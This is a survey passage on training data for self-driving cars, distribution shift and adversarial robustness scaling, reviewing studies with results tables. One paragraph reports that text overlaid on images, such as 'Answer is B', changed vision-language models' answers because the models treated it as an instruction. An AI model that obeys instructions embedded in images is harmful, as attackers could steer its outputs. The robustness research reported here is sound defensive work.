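When real recordings are scarce or incomplete, developers can generate what is missing. *OpenLongTail* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts with real videos of rare events from a single front camera. It estimates how the car moved and generates the views that side and rear cameras would have recorded. This makes ordinary dashcam footage usable for models that need input from several cameras.

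Alpamayo R1, a model that turns camera images into driving decisions, was trained on such data and tested on rare events in a simulator where its decisions controlled the car.

| Additional training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| 10,000 random trajectories | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| Random trajectories and real rare events | 0.764 | 0% |
| Random trajectories and rare events with generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
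| As above, plus converted Waymo videos | 0.748 | 5.6% |

The generated views worked almost as well as real ones. But the random trajectories account for most of the fall in collisions, and the runs with rare events had more data in total, so the table does not compare equal amounts of random and chosen data. The test sample also looks small. Liu and colleagues describe 53 test events, but the collision rates are consistent with counts out of 17 or 18, so the drop from 11.1% to zero would be a difference of two events.

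Adding the Waymo videos improved the scores for cyclists, uncommon vehicles and work zones but lowered the score for complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. The researchers explain that Waymo's videos contain few intersections where people or cones direct traffic, which are common in the other source. Adding long-tail data can therefore worsen results on rare situations that the new data seldom includes.

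In *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026) generate dangerous events for training. They cite an estimate that safety-critical interactions take up less than 0.03% of driving time, or about one second per hour. Their method searches for movements of another vehicle that would make a particular driving model crash, rejects cases where the crash could not be avoided, and renders the rest as video. Training on 50 of these scenes cut the collision rate in simulation from 28.0% to 12.2% for one model and from 37.5% to 19.2% for another.

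The scenes worked best on the model they were made for. The second model's collision rate fell by 18.3 points when it trained on its own scenes, but by 6.7 points when it trained on scenes made for the first model. These gains came from better planning. The perception part stayed unchanged, since the second model had already detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. It is an open question whether 50 generated scenes could help as much with a detector that fails to see an unusual object.

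### Why selection can beat the random curve

Hutter's power law applies to examples drawn at random from the road. It no longer applies when a developer chooses the examples, because this changes their frequencies in the training set.

In an invented example, the memorizing learner faces situations of which the i-th most common has probability 0.61/i², which corresponds to α = 1. After 10,000 random examples, the chance that the next situation is new is about 0.7%. Most of those examples are wasted on repeats, since the most common situation alone accounts for about 6,100 of them. If the developer instead collects ten examples of each of the 1,000 most common situations, the training set is the same size but the chance falls to 0.06%. Random sampling would need about 1.3 million examples to match that.

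Searching recordings for rare situations reduces labeling and training much more than it reduces driving. The thousandth most common situation has a probability of about one in 1.6 million, so finding ten examples of it takes about 16 million recordings. A fleet can record that many, but people cannot label them all, so the benefit depends on how well the search software finds the right ones. Staged and simulated scenes avoid the wait for a real encounter, but they may look different from real ones.

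The remaining 0.06% comes from situations outside the list. Ten thousand more examples of the listed situations would not reduce it, whereas random sampling keeps finding new situations and eventually does better than any fixed list. This is another reason to keep some randomly sampled data, besides the forgetting that Xia and colleagues observed.

### Situations that nobody listed

People can search for a rare object, such as a wheelchair, only if they have thought of it. Selecting clips with an existing model removes the need to list objects in advance, but the model can miss hazards too. BADAS-1.0 could pass on to reviewers only the clips it rated as risky, so a hazard that it confidently rated as safe would stay in the archive. Xia and colleagues select by the model's actual error, which they can measure because each video shows the path the person took. A detector has no such reference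 for an object that nobody labeled. The automatic search of Seyam and colleagues finds attacks that no one specified, but they all involve vehicles moving dangerously rather than unusual objects, such as a sofa on the motorway.

Some signals can reveal a hazard without identifying it. Hard braking shows that a driver reacted to something, and the training set of BADAS-2.0 includes 34,900 hard-braking events. Lidar can detect a solid object on a road that the camera model classifies as empty. Neither signal helps when the driver and all the sensors miss the hazard.

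Developers can at least estimate how often new kinds of situation will appear. Hutter notes that the formula for the learner's error also appears in statistical work on the chance of discovering a new species. It implies that the chance of the next example showing a new kind of situation is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the number of random examples. If reviewers sort a million randomly chosen clips and find 700 kinds of situation that occur only once, about 0.07% of future clips will show a new kind. The estimate depends on how finely the reviewers divide situations into kinds, and it doesn't measure how dangerous the new ones will be.

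## Bad weather, poor images and unfamiliar places

A detector that finds pedestrians reliably on a clear day may miss them in fog, at night or in a city that looks different from the ones it was trained on. Such a difference between the training data and the conditions of use is called a distribution shift.

People claim that larger models make fewer errors than smaller ones under distribution shift, and also that they lose less accuracy when conditions change. The first claim can be true when the second is false. The first concerns how many pedestrians a car misses in fog, while the second concerns how well its record in clear weather predicts its performance in fog.

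### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues (2021) found that models' accuracy on shifted data tends to rise in a straight line with their accuracy on familiar data, a pattern known as "accuracy on the line". Anyone who knows the line for a particular shift can estimate a model's accuracy on the shifted data from its accuracy on familiar data.

Some models do better than the line predicts. Taori and colleagues (2020) called this advantage effective robustness:

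effective robustness = shifted accuracy − (m · ordinary accuracy + k),

where m is the slope of the line and k is its intercept, both fitted to many models. In an invented example, a small model has an ordinary accuracy of 80% and a large one 90%. The table shows what happens to them on a steep line (m = 1.2, k = −30) and on a shallow one (m = 0.8, k = 2).

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
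| Ordinary accuracy | 80% | 90% |
| Shifted accuracy, steep line | 66% | 78% |
| Loss, steep line | 14 points | 12 points |
| Shifted accuracy, shallow line | 66% | 74% |
| Loss, shallow line | 14 points | 16 points |

The large model is more accurate on shifted data in both cases, but its accuracy drops less than the smaller model's only on the steep line. Its effective robustness is zero on both lines because its ordinary accuracy fully predicts its shifted accuracy. A third model with 80% ordinary and 74% shifted accuracy would have an effective robustness of eight points on the steep line, which predicts 66% shifted accuracy.

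A model can also lose fewer percentage points of accuracy than another while its error rate grows by a larger factor. On the steep line, the small model's error rate rises from 20% to 34%, or 1.7 times, and the large model's rises from 10% to 22%, or 2.2 times. A developer who assumed that each model would keep its ordinary error rate in the new conditions would therefore underestimate the large model's errors by a larger factor.

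### A hundred models on new kinds of image

In *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*, Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) found broad support for the first claim. They fine-tuned 100 public models, with three million to 600 million parameters, on several tasks and tested each on a kind of image withheld from fine-tuning. In the PACS collection, for example, the models learned seven classes from photographs, cartoons and sketches, then had to recognize them in paintings. The experiments on four such collections took over 120,000 GPU hours. A fifth collection, Camelyon17, contains tissue images from several hospitals, and the researchers held back one hospital's images for testing.

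Error on the held-out images fell almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. The table compares ResNet-50, a standard network with 26 million parameters, with the best pre-trained model. The middle column shows ResNet-50 trained with the best of many methods designed to cope with shifts.

| Collection | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, best training method | Best pre-trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
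| PACS | 88.1% | 89.1% | 96.7% |
| OfficeHome | 62.7% | 64.7% | 87.4% |
| DomainNet | 58.4% | 59.5% | 77.8% |
| VLCS | 76.4% | 77.5% | 82.2% |

On OfficeHome, choosing a better model added 22.7 points to the best result for ResNet-50 and removed nearly two-thirds of its errors, while the special training methods added at most two points. However, the best models were Vision Transformers pre-trained on about 14 million images, so they differed from ResNet-50 in design and training data as well as size. Comparisons within a single design are better evidence for the effect of size, and in almost every design the larger models did better. More pre-training images also helped.

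Once the models did well on familiar images, their accuracy on those images was closely correlated with their accuracy on held-back images. Much of the gain on held-back images may therefore be what a linear trend like Miller's would predict from their accuracy on familiar ones.

Some newer training recipes were exceptions to this trend. They raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy by more than five points, but the resulting models often did worse than the original model after fine-tuning and testing on the held-back images. EfficientNets, which were designed by an automatic search for high validation accuracy, also fell below the trend. Neither weakness showed up on altered versions of ImageNet, so a developer who tests a model only on variations of its original benchmark could miss this kind of failure.

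### Generated fog, rain and snow

In *CNS-Bench*, Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025) measured how much accuracy models lose as conditions gradually worsen. They used an image generator to make pictures of 100 ImageNet classes, then strengthened one condition at a time while keeping the object's shape and position similar. The 14 conditions were snow, rain, fog, smog, dust, sandstorms and eight styles, such as cartoons and tattoos. An automatic filter removed pictures that no longer showed the right object, leaving about 192,000.

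The main score, relative corruption error, is the accuracy a model loses divided by the accuracy that AlexNet, a 2012 network, loses on the same images. A model that scores 0.5 loses half as much accuracy as AlexNet. The table shows five sizes of DeiT-3, a Vision Transformer trained with a modern recipe.

| DeiT-3 model | Accuracy, no added condition | Accuracy, strongest condition | Relative corruption error |
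|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 92% | 77% | 0.747 |
| Medium | 92% | 78% | 0.758 |
| Base | 91% | 79% | 0.610 |
| Large | 91% | 80% | 0.574 |
| Huge | 92% | 81% | 0.583 |

The largest model lost 11 points and the smallest 15, which seems to support the second claim, but larger models also have higher ordinary accuracy. Dünkel and colleagues removed the part of shifted accuracy that ordinary accuracy predicts, and the remainder had a slightly negative correlation with model size (−0.358). They conclude that higher ordinary accuracy explains the whole improvement.

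That conclusion is less certain than the trend in the table, because size and ordinary accuracy rise together within a family of models, and five models provide little evidence for separating their effects. The five models also scored within about a point of each other on the generated images with no added condition, so accuracy on those images would not have predicted which model lost the least.

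The slope of the line determines whether raising ordinary accuracy also reduces the accuracy lost under shift. Dünkel and colleagues found slopes between about 0.5 and 2.5 across conditions and severities. Where the slope is above 1, raising ordinary accuracy narrows the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy, even without effective robustness. This benefit disappears for shifts with a shallower slope.

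Generated bad weather may be too easy a test for vision models. Researchers trained a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of object and tested it on both real and generated bad weather. Its accuracy on the generated images stayed at about 95% up to medium severity and then fell, most of all in fog, which can hide the object. Its accuracy on the real photographs was lower still. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to other changes in the real photographs, such as noise and poor image quality, and a car in a storm may face several of these changes at once.

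### Shortcuts that work only in familiar places

A model can reach high accuracy through shortcut learning, which means relying on a clue that happens to accompany the right answer. In *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025) tested this on Waterbirds, a set of pictures where water birds usually appear against water and land birds against land. Standard classifiers reached 88.8% accuracy overall, but only 32.2% on the group they handled worst, which shows one kind of bird against a background unusual for it.

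Making the classifier larger did not improve accuracy on Waterbirds. The researchers moved from ResNet-50 to ResNet-152, which has more than twice as many parameters, and tried different training settings for each size. They trained these networks from scratch, whereas Naganuma and colleagues' models were pre-trained.

This result arises partly because training changes a classifier most where its answers are wrong or uncertain. Once the classifier can use the background to label most of the pictures confidently and correctly, it learns little more from those pictures about the shape of the bird. The few exceptions, such as a duck on grass, still produce large errors, but a network with enough parameters can memorize them one by one. The training error then approaches zero, even though the model has not learned a rule for ducks on grass.

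Li, Kumar and Pathak also studied the problem in a simple mathematical setting. Each example has a label y, which is either +1 or −1, and three kinds of feature:

- The core feature is y plus a small random error with a standard deviation of 0.15, so its sign almost always gives the right label.
- The shortcut feature has the same sign as y in 90% of examples and the opposite sign in the other 10%.
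- The remaining 1,024 features are random noise.

A perfect rule would use only the core feature. Logistic regression, which learns the boundary between the two classes, relied heavily on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. Linear discriminant analysis, which models what each class looks like, gave the shortcut almost no weight after 16 examples. This advantage depended on a reliable core feature, and when the researchers raised that feature's standard deviation to 0.6, linear discriminant analysis did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data.

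More data eventually helped logistic regression because one example in ten contradicted the shortcut. But if a hospital uses one scanner for all its cancer patients and another for everyone else, a classifier could learn to recognize the scanner, and a million more scans from that hospital would only reinforce the shortcut. A much smaller set from a hospital that uses both scanners for both groups would expose it. In driving, more recordings from a city where people nearly always cross at marked crossings could similarly reinforce a shortcut.

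Li, Kumar and Pathak trained standard classifiers to find tumours in images from the Camelyon17 dataset. The classifiers were right on 95.2% of images from familiar hospitals but only 78.3% from a new one, so their error rate was about 4.5 times as high at the new hospital. Differences in how hospitals stain and prepare tissue are a likely cause.

### Why pre-training changes the effect of size

Naganuma and colleagues found that larger models did better on Camelyon17, as on their other collections, so the failure of larger networks on Waterbirds does not extend to every shift. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared networks with and without ImageNet pre-training. They built controlled shifts from five datasets, for example by making an object's colour match its shape in nearly all training images but not in the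 test images. They also used three real-world datasets: wildlife pictures from new camera locations, satellite images from other years and regions, and the Camelyon17 tissue images. The table gives average accuracy on the shifted data.

| Network | Controlled, from scratch | Controlled, pre-trained | Real-world, from scratch | Real-world, pre-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 62.4% | 81.5% | 53.9% | 61.6% |
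| ResNet-50 | 60.1% | 82.6% | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| ResNet-101 | 57.0% | 80.0% | 47.0% | 67.5% |

Without pre-training, accuracy fell as the networks grew. With pre-training, the two larger networks beat the smallest by about six points on the real-world data, although ResNet-101 did no better than ResNet-50. A likely reason for the difference pre-training made is that a large network trained from scratch on a narrow dataset can memorize exceptions but has few examples from which to learn general features. With pre-training, it learns those features from a much wider range of images.

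The result matters for developers with little data of their own. For example, a hospital that trains a bigger network from scratch on its own scans could end up with a model that performs worse at other hospitals than a small one would.

### Blurred, flipped and resized images

VLMs were trained on far more varied images than these classifiers, but small changes to a picture can still greatly reduce their accuracy. In *VLM-RobustBench*, Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026) tested 11 models with four billion to 30 billion parameters under 133 settings. These included noise, blur, fog, rain and snow at three strengths, and simple changes such as turning the picture upside down. The table shows results for two model families on MMBench, a test of 869 multiple-choice questions that depend strongly on the picture.

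| Model | Accuracy, unaltered images | Relative error on altered images | Settings with severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 88.4% | 77.5 | 5 of 133 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 90.2% | 70.8 | 7 of 133 |
| Qwen3-VL, 30 billion | 90.7% | 62.9 | 5 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5, 4 billion | 86.3% | 98.3 | 13 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 89.1% | 81.2 | 11 of 133 |
| InternVL3.5, 14 billion | 86.6% | 92.0 | 12 of 133 |

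The relative error compares each model's errors on altered images with those of Gemma-3-12B, which scores 100. A failure is severe if the model's accuracy is more than a tenth lower on altered images than on unaltered ones.

Qwen3-VL's relative error fell at each step in size, which supports the first claim. The second claim gets little support, because the largest model failed severely in as many settings as the smallest. The 30-billion-parameter model uses only about three billion parameters at a time, so its size is not directly comparable with the others. InternVL3.5 improved and then got worse as size increased. The differences between families were larger than those between sizes. The smallest Qwen3-VL model had fewer severe failures than any InternVL3.5 model.

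How bad a picture looks to a person was a poor predictor of how much the models' scores fell. Strong darkening lowered MMBench scores by an average of 1.6 points across nine models, while the mildest level of "glass blur", which resembles a view through textured glass, lowered them by 8.1. Turning the picture upside down lowered them by 10.3. The largest drops, of up to 34 points, came from resampling and from distortions that bend the image.

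Saxena and colleagues suggest that the design of the image encoder is responsible, because shifting detail within and between the patches it processes may disrupt it more than changing the brightness does. They did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, car developers should worry about raindrops on the lens, which bend the image, and about software that resizes camera frames. The six settings that did the most damage, relative to the benefit of having a picture, included no weather effects. But adding fog to a clear photograph with software cannot reproduce everything that real fog does to a camera.

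### Higher accuracy, less stable answers

A model's accuracy can stay the same even when many of its answers change. In a hypothetical test of 100 questions, a small model gets 60 right. After a slight change to the pictures, five right answers become wrong and five wrong ones become right. A larger model gets 70 right, and ten answers change in each direction. Accuracy stays at 60% for the small model and 70% for the larger one, but 20 of the larger model's answers switch between right and wrong, compared with ten of the small model's.

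In *Same Answer, Different Representations*, Wani, Suglia and colleagues (2026) found this kind of instability in eight VLMs. They moved, cropped, resized and rotated pictures, and overlaid text such as "Answer is B", which always named an option the model had not chosen. The table shows accuracy on SEEDBench, a test of visual understanding, and the share of altered pictures for which the overlaid text changed the answer. MMMU is a harder test with college-level questions.

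| Model | SEEDBench accuracy | Answers changed, SEEDBench | Answers changed, MMMU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL, 2 billion | 61.7% | 19.2% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3-VL, 4 billion | 65.4% | 27.0% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 65.7% | 19.6% | 38.5% |
| Qwen3-VL, 32 billion | 44.1% | 34.3% | 39.3% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 0.5 billion | 33.0% | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| LLaVA-OneVision, 7 billion | 55.9% | 8.7% | 12.6% |
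| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 47.0% | 20.3% | 20.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 53.0% | 31.6% | 31.8% |

The smallest model in each family was the most stable, but instability did not rise steadily with size. On MMMU, the share of changed answers for Qwen3-VL peaked at four billion parameters. The 32-billion-parameter model's low accuracy may come from the scoring method, which picks the most probable option instead of letting the model write an answer, so the researchers do not rely on that model for their conclusion.

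Stable answers are of little value if most of them are wrong. The smallest LLaVA model changed the fewest answers, but its accuracy was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options. A model that makes little use of the picture will give the same answer when the picture changes.

Much of the effect of the overlaid text comes from the model reading it. Text that named an answer changed 19.2% of the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model's answers, compared with 6.4% for random characters and 4.3% for an empty box. Wani and colleagues conclude that the model treats the text as an instruction. Larger models may be more vulnerable partly because they read better, which also makes them easier to mislead on purpose.

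Some of the changes to the picture involved no text, so reading cannot explain their effects. Rotating the picture by 30 degrees changed 17.3% of the smaller Gemma model's answers and 25.9% of the larger one's. Shifting it sideways by up to 16 pixels changed 9.7% and 14.5%, respectively. Rotation can occasionally change the correct answer because some questions ask where things are, but a small sideways shift rarely does.

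Such changes barely affect average accuracy. In one set of 27,944 shifted pictures, the two-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model went from right to wrong 694 times and from wrong to right 618 times. Its accuracy fell by 0.3 percentage points, although 4.7% of its answers switched. In a car, a pedestrian could appear and disappear in the model's output from frame to frame. A tracker can bridge short gaps, but a planner that reacted to every change would brake erratically. The study tested separate still pictures, so it does not show how often this would happen in video.

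### Internal stability and accuracy

The training method can reverse the effect of size on a model's internal stability. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, measured how much a model's internal description of a picture changes when the picture is compressed, blurred, darkened or covered with artificial fog. Larger CLIP models were generally less stable than smaller ones, but the larger of two DINOv2 models, which learn from pictures without captions, was more stable.

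These internal differences did not match the differences in accuracy on the generated images in CNS-Bench. Under the strongest conditions, the CLIP model ViT-L/14 lost about five points and the smaller ViT-B/16 about six, although Liu, Jiang and colleagues found the larger one less stable. The giant DINOv2 model lost seven points, one more than the large model, even though its internal descriptions were more stable. The two studies altered pictures in different ways, and the gaps are only a point each. Still, a developer choosing between model sizes should measure errors directly, because a model's internal description of an image can change a lot without changing its answer.

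### What matters more than size

Changes in training can matter more than changes in size. Dünkel and colleagues compared ways of training the same Vision Transformer, ViT-B/16. Its relative corruption error was 0.926 after ordinary training with ImageNet labels and 0.722 after pre-training on the larger ImageNet-21k. With DINO, a method that first learns from ImageNet pictures without their labels, it was 0.636. This range is wider than the gap between the best and worst of the five DeiT-3 sizes.

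Varying the training images also helps. Jeon and colleagues took a pre-trained ResNet-18 and randomly changed the colours, angles and other properties of its training images. The best set of changes raised its average accuracy on the real-world datasets from 61.6% to 70.3%. The unmodified ResNet-101, which has about four times as many parameters, scored slightly lower at 67.5%, although the margins of error overlap.

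Changing the training objective can help where increasing model size does not. Li, Kumar and Pathak tested a generative classifier, which learns what pictures of each class look like and then picks the class that best fits a new picture. It has to model the bird as well as the background, so learning the background alone is not enough. It reached 79.4% accuracy on the worst group in Waterbirds, compared with 32.2% for the standard classifier, and 90.8% in the new hospital, compared with 78.3%. But the generative model had 395 million parameters, far more than any of the ResNets, so the image tests do not fully rule out a contribution from size. It is also much too slow for a car, since it has to run many times for each picture.

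Training a standard classifier on better-balanced data is simpler and sometimes works as well. In a blond-hair recognition task where the training pictures contained few blond men, the generative classifier raised accuracy on the worst group from 50.5% to 69.4%. A standard classifier trained on a better-balanced selection of the same pictures reached 68.9% and had higher overall accuracy.

All these methods are limited by the kind of shift. In Jeon and colleagues' controlled tests, misleading correlations harmed performance more than rare or new values of a property such as colour. Adding a second kind of shift to a misleading correlation made almost no further difference. Broad training data also has to include the right kind of variety to help. Seven general models released between 2021 and 2024, including GPT-4o, scored between 50% and 68% on the tumour images without further training,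 where guessing gives 50%.

Naganuma and colleagues excluded models trained on billions of web images because those collections might contain pictures like the ones in the tests. Such overlap spoils an experiment on unfamiliar data, but the developer of a car wants it, because snow is no longer unfamiliar once the training set contains enough of it. A larger dataset helps in this way only if the extra recordings come from new conditions.

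### Night, storms and new cities

The experiments above used classifiers and general VLMs. None tested how a driving detector's misses in real fog or in a new city change with its size. Their results support trying a larger pre-trained model but do not show how many more pedestrians it would find.

If misses fell more slowly with model size in fog than in clear weather, the overall miss rate would overstate the gain in fog, as in the earlier example of pedestrians at night. A developer could check this by training models of several sizes on the same recordings and plotting each model's miss rate by day against its miss rate at night or in rain. The public Waymo data contains few night scenes, so it would allow only a rough first test. To test unfamiliar places, the developer would leave one city out of the training data, as the tissue studies did with a hospital. The recordings behind Waymo's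 STELLAR cover enough cities to allow a separate test for each. Gradually adding recordings from the missing city would then show how much local data a large model needs to do as well there as elsewhere.

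## Images altered on purpose to cause mistakes

An adversarial example is an image that somebody has altered on purpose to make a model answer wrongly, whereas fog and snow lower a model's accuracy by chance. The change is usually so small that a person still sees the original object. The attacker may alter the image file or a physical object in front of the camera, such as a road sign.

Most accuracy figures describe the average case, which is how often a model is right on typical images, including images with typical noise or blur. Security depends on the worst case, because an attacker needs only one alteration that works. Let x be an image, y its correct label, f the model and S the set of permitted alterations δ. Then

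average-case error = share of images and randomly chosen δ in S for which f(x + δ) ≠ y

worst-case error = share of images for which at least one δ in S gives f(x + δ) ≠ y.

Suppose that, for every image, one permitted alteration in a million fools a model. Its average-case error is 0.0001% and its worst-case error is 100%. If a larger model halves the number of harmful alterations for each image, the average-case error halves, but the worst-case error stays at 100%. The worst-case error falls only when some images have no harmful alterations left.

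Researchers usually report robust accuracy, which is one minus the worst-case error. They cannot check every alteration, so they run a fixed set of attacks, usually the set called AutoAttack, and count the images on which every attack fails. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) points out that the result is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy, because a stronger attack may exist.

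Most of the scaling evidence comes from CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures 32 pixels wide in ten classes, such as horse and truck. In the usual test, an attack may change each colour value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard, a network with ordinary training classifies 94.8% of unaltered pictures correctly and none of the attacked ones.

### A scaling law for adversarial training

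The main defence is adversarial training. At each step, the training software searches for alterations that raise the model's error on the current images, then adjusts the model to answer correctly despite them. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), this search meant that each step took about nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

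Their study presents the first scaling laws for adversarial training that include the quality of the data. The team trained eight network sizes, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on 5 to 100 million pictures. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, so image generators supplied the rest, at seven levels of quality. For synthetic pictures that match the real ones perfectly on the quality measure, the fitted law is

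L = 6.69/N^0.24 + 9.89/D^0.23 + 0.48,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training pictures and L is a loss that combines performance on ordinary and attacked pictures. A second fit converts the loss into robust accuracy, which is about 1.2575 − 0.7496·L. The table shows what the two formulas predict when N and D grow together.

| Parameters and training pictures (each) | Training compute (FLOPs) | Predicted robust accuracy |
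|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 8 × 10¹⁹ | 73.0% |
| 1 billion | 8 × 10²¹ | 80.0% |
| 10 billion | 8 × 10²³ | 84.1% |
| 100 billion | 8 × 10²⁵ | 86.4% |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 89.8% |

Each row takes 100 times as much compute as the one before. At these exponents, halving the removable part of the error takes about 18 times as many parameters and 20 times as many pictures, or roughly 370 times the compute. The same reduction in ordinary ImageNet error took about 7 times the compute for the models of Zhai and colleagues, and about 21 times for the CLIP models of Nezhurina and colleagues. The tests differ too much for an exact comparison, but the gap is large.

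The best model that Bartoldson and colleagues trained was right on 73.7% of attacked pictures and 93.7% of unaltered ones. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reports that the best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on unaltered pictures. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that matching human performance on attacked pictures would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end chips.

The predicted plateau of about 90% depends on the quality of the synthetic pictures and the choice of formula. With pictures from one of the best generators in the study, the floor in the loss rises from 0.48 to 0.56, which lowers the plateau to about 84%. Another formula the team fitted gives a floor of 0.52 for perfect pictures, which puts the plateau at about 87%.

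The law also showed that the previous best model, with 267 million parameters, was too large for the compute used to train it. A model with 79 million parameters, trained on more images with the same compute, raised robust accuracy from 70.7% to 71.6%.

### Altered pictures that also fool people

A plateau below 100% could mean that the formula is wrong or that some attacked pictures have no right answer. To find out, Bartoldson and colleagues examined the 2,629 test pictures on which attacks had fooled their best model. Three members of the team and GPT-4 labeled each one and rated their confidence.

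The three people did about 25 percentage points worse on the altered pictures than on the originals. The researchers counted a picture as valid if at least two of the four labelers got it right, or if one person did so with high confidence. 727 pictures were invalid. In 39% of these, the alteration had produced a clear picture of something else, and the model and most of the people made the same mistake. The rest showed no clear object. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, where the team works, gives the example of a horse that could pass for a dog after the alteration.

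If people would have labeled all the other test pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked set would be 90.5%. This is close to the predicted plateau, which the researchers take as support for their law. The match may be partly luck, since the alternative formula puts the plateau at 87% and the human figure comes from three members of the team. The attacks were designed to fool the model, so the figure does not show how well people would do against alterations designed to fool people.

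Without the 727 invalid pictures, the model's robust accuracy rises from 73.7% to 79.5%, and estimated human accuracy rises to 96.5%. Faulty test pictures therefore account for some of the model's errors, but the model is still 17 points below the human estimate.

### The record since 2024

In April 2026 the model from Bartoldson and colleagues still led the RobustBench ranking, where the best entry from 2018 has a robust accuracy of 44.0%. A modified version of the model had scored 75.3% on AutoAttack, but an attack designed for its defence lowered that to 73.1%. Bunzel's survey still gives the higher figure. A defence can therefore appear to improve robustness until somebody designs the right attack, a problem that tests of average error do not have.

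*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher result that is not on the leaderboard. Its Vision Transformer reached 75.0% accuracy under AutoAttack and 95.8% on unaltered pictures. Robust accuracy rose slowly with scale. Using a model with roughly three times as many parameters raised it from 71.3% to 72.2%, while training the smaller model three times as long instead raised it to 72.5%. The larger model reached 75.0% after five times as much training.

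### More compute or more data

Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023) related robust accuracy to compute alone in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, a few months before Bartoldson's study. They trained 320 models with different sizes, training lengths and attack strengths, and fitted a curve to the best result at each level of compute. Robust accuracy grew as compute to the power 0.01, so ten times the compute multiplies robust accuracy by 1.023, which would raise 60% to 61.4%.

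This growth is much slower than in the law of Bartoldson and colleagues, probably because Debenedetti and colleagues used at most one million synthetic pictures. They found that adding synthetic pictures helped more than adding compute. When they repeated a published training recipe, they reached a robust accuracy of only 59.9%, compared with the published 63.6%. Small unnoticed differences in training can therefore outweigh the gain from ten times the compute.

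Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, isolated the effect of data by training networks on parts of CIFAR-10, with more passes over the smaller parts to keep compute equal. Their networks limit how much any change in the picture can affect the output, which makes it possible to prove that no permitted alteration will change the answer. Each doubling of the data raised the share of pictures with a correct answer and such a proof by about five percentage points. More compute on the same data helped much less, and the gains leveled off.

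The gain of five points per doubling cannot continue up to 100%, and the curve on an easier dataset flattened near the top. The percentages are also not comparable with those on RobustBench, because the permitted alterations were of a different kind, with a limit on the total change to the picture.

Developers can also spend extra compute when the finished model answers a question. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025), a study of VLMs, reports that this protected against strong alterations mainly in models that were already robust, and suggests that it is no substitute for adversarial training.

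### Why the worst case improves slowly

Part of the explanation is that ordinary classifiers rely on faint patterns that an attacker can erase. Prach and Lampert illustrate this with an artificial problem in which each example has many large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature whose sign always gives the correct label. The large features also determine the label, but by an arbitrary rule that a learner can discover only by seeing every combination.

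An ordinary classifier can always be right by using the tiny feature. A robust classifier cannot use it, because a small alteration sets it to zero, so it must memorize combinations of the large features. With 20 large features there are about a million combinations, and each additional one doubles that number. Like Hutter's memorizing learner, the robust classifier faces a new situation for every combination. Prach and Lampert proved that for any amount of training data, there are problems of this type on which a perfect robust classifier exists but every learning method does barely better than guessing on average.

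Real pictures have a somewhat similar structure, though less extreme. The researchers split the CIFAR-10 pictures into 3,072 independent patterns, ordered by how strongly they vary from picture to picture. After they removed the strongest 512, only about 2% of the variation remained, but an ordinary network trained on that remainder still reached about 85% accuracy. When the pictures contained only the 16 strongest patterns and the faint ones, an ordinary network reached 86% and a robust one 35%.

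The robust networks had enough capacity to fit all their training pictures, but they failed on new ones. Prach and Lampert conclude that data is the current bottleneck, and they expect larger models to help once there is much more data.

Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, so it is a point in a 3,072-dimensional space. Real pictures of cats vary in only about 20 independent ways, but the pictures that an ordinary network labels "cat" with over 90% confidence vary in about 3,060, and most of them look like noise to people. Because this set extends in almost every dimension, almost any picture of a truck lies close to some picture that the network confidently calls a cat.

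Across 18 networks, those with smaller sets of this kind had higher robust accuracy, although this correlation does not prove that set size is the cause. A CLIP model trained on a huge web collection had the same problem, as its set had over 135,000 of a possible 150,528 dimensions. A model trained on more ordinary images can learn what cats look like without learning to reject the vast number of inputs that are nothing like cats.

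### Thirty-six models and untuned alterations

Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging trend in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They compared 36 public models with 20 million to 2.9 billion parameters, trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They changed the colours of ImageNet pictures, covered them with geometric masks, added other objects, and applied noise, blur and artistic styles. The attack success rate is the share of pictures that a model gets right before the alteration and wrong after it.

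Success rates were 3.2 percentage points lower for each tenfold increase in training data and 13.4 points lower for each tenfold increase in parameters. Because the larger models had usually been trained on more data (the correlation was 0.59), the researchers also fitted both factors together. The difference then shrank to 0.5 points for data but was still 12.5 points for size.

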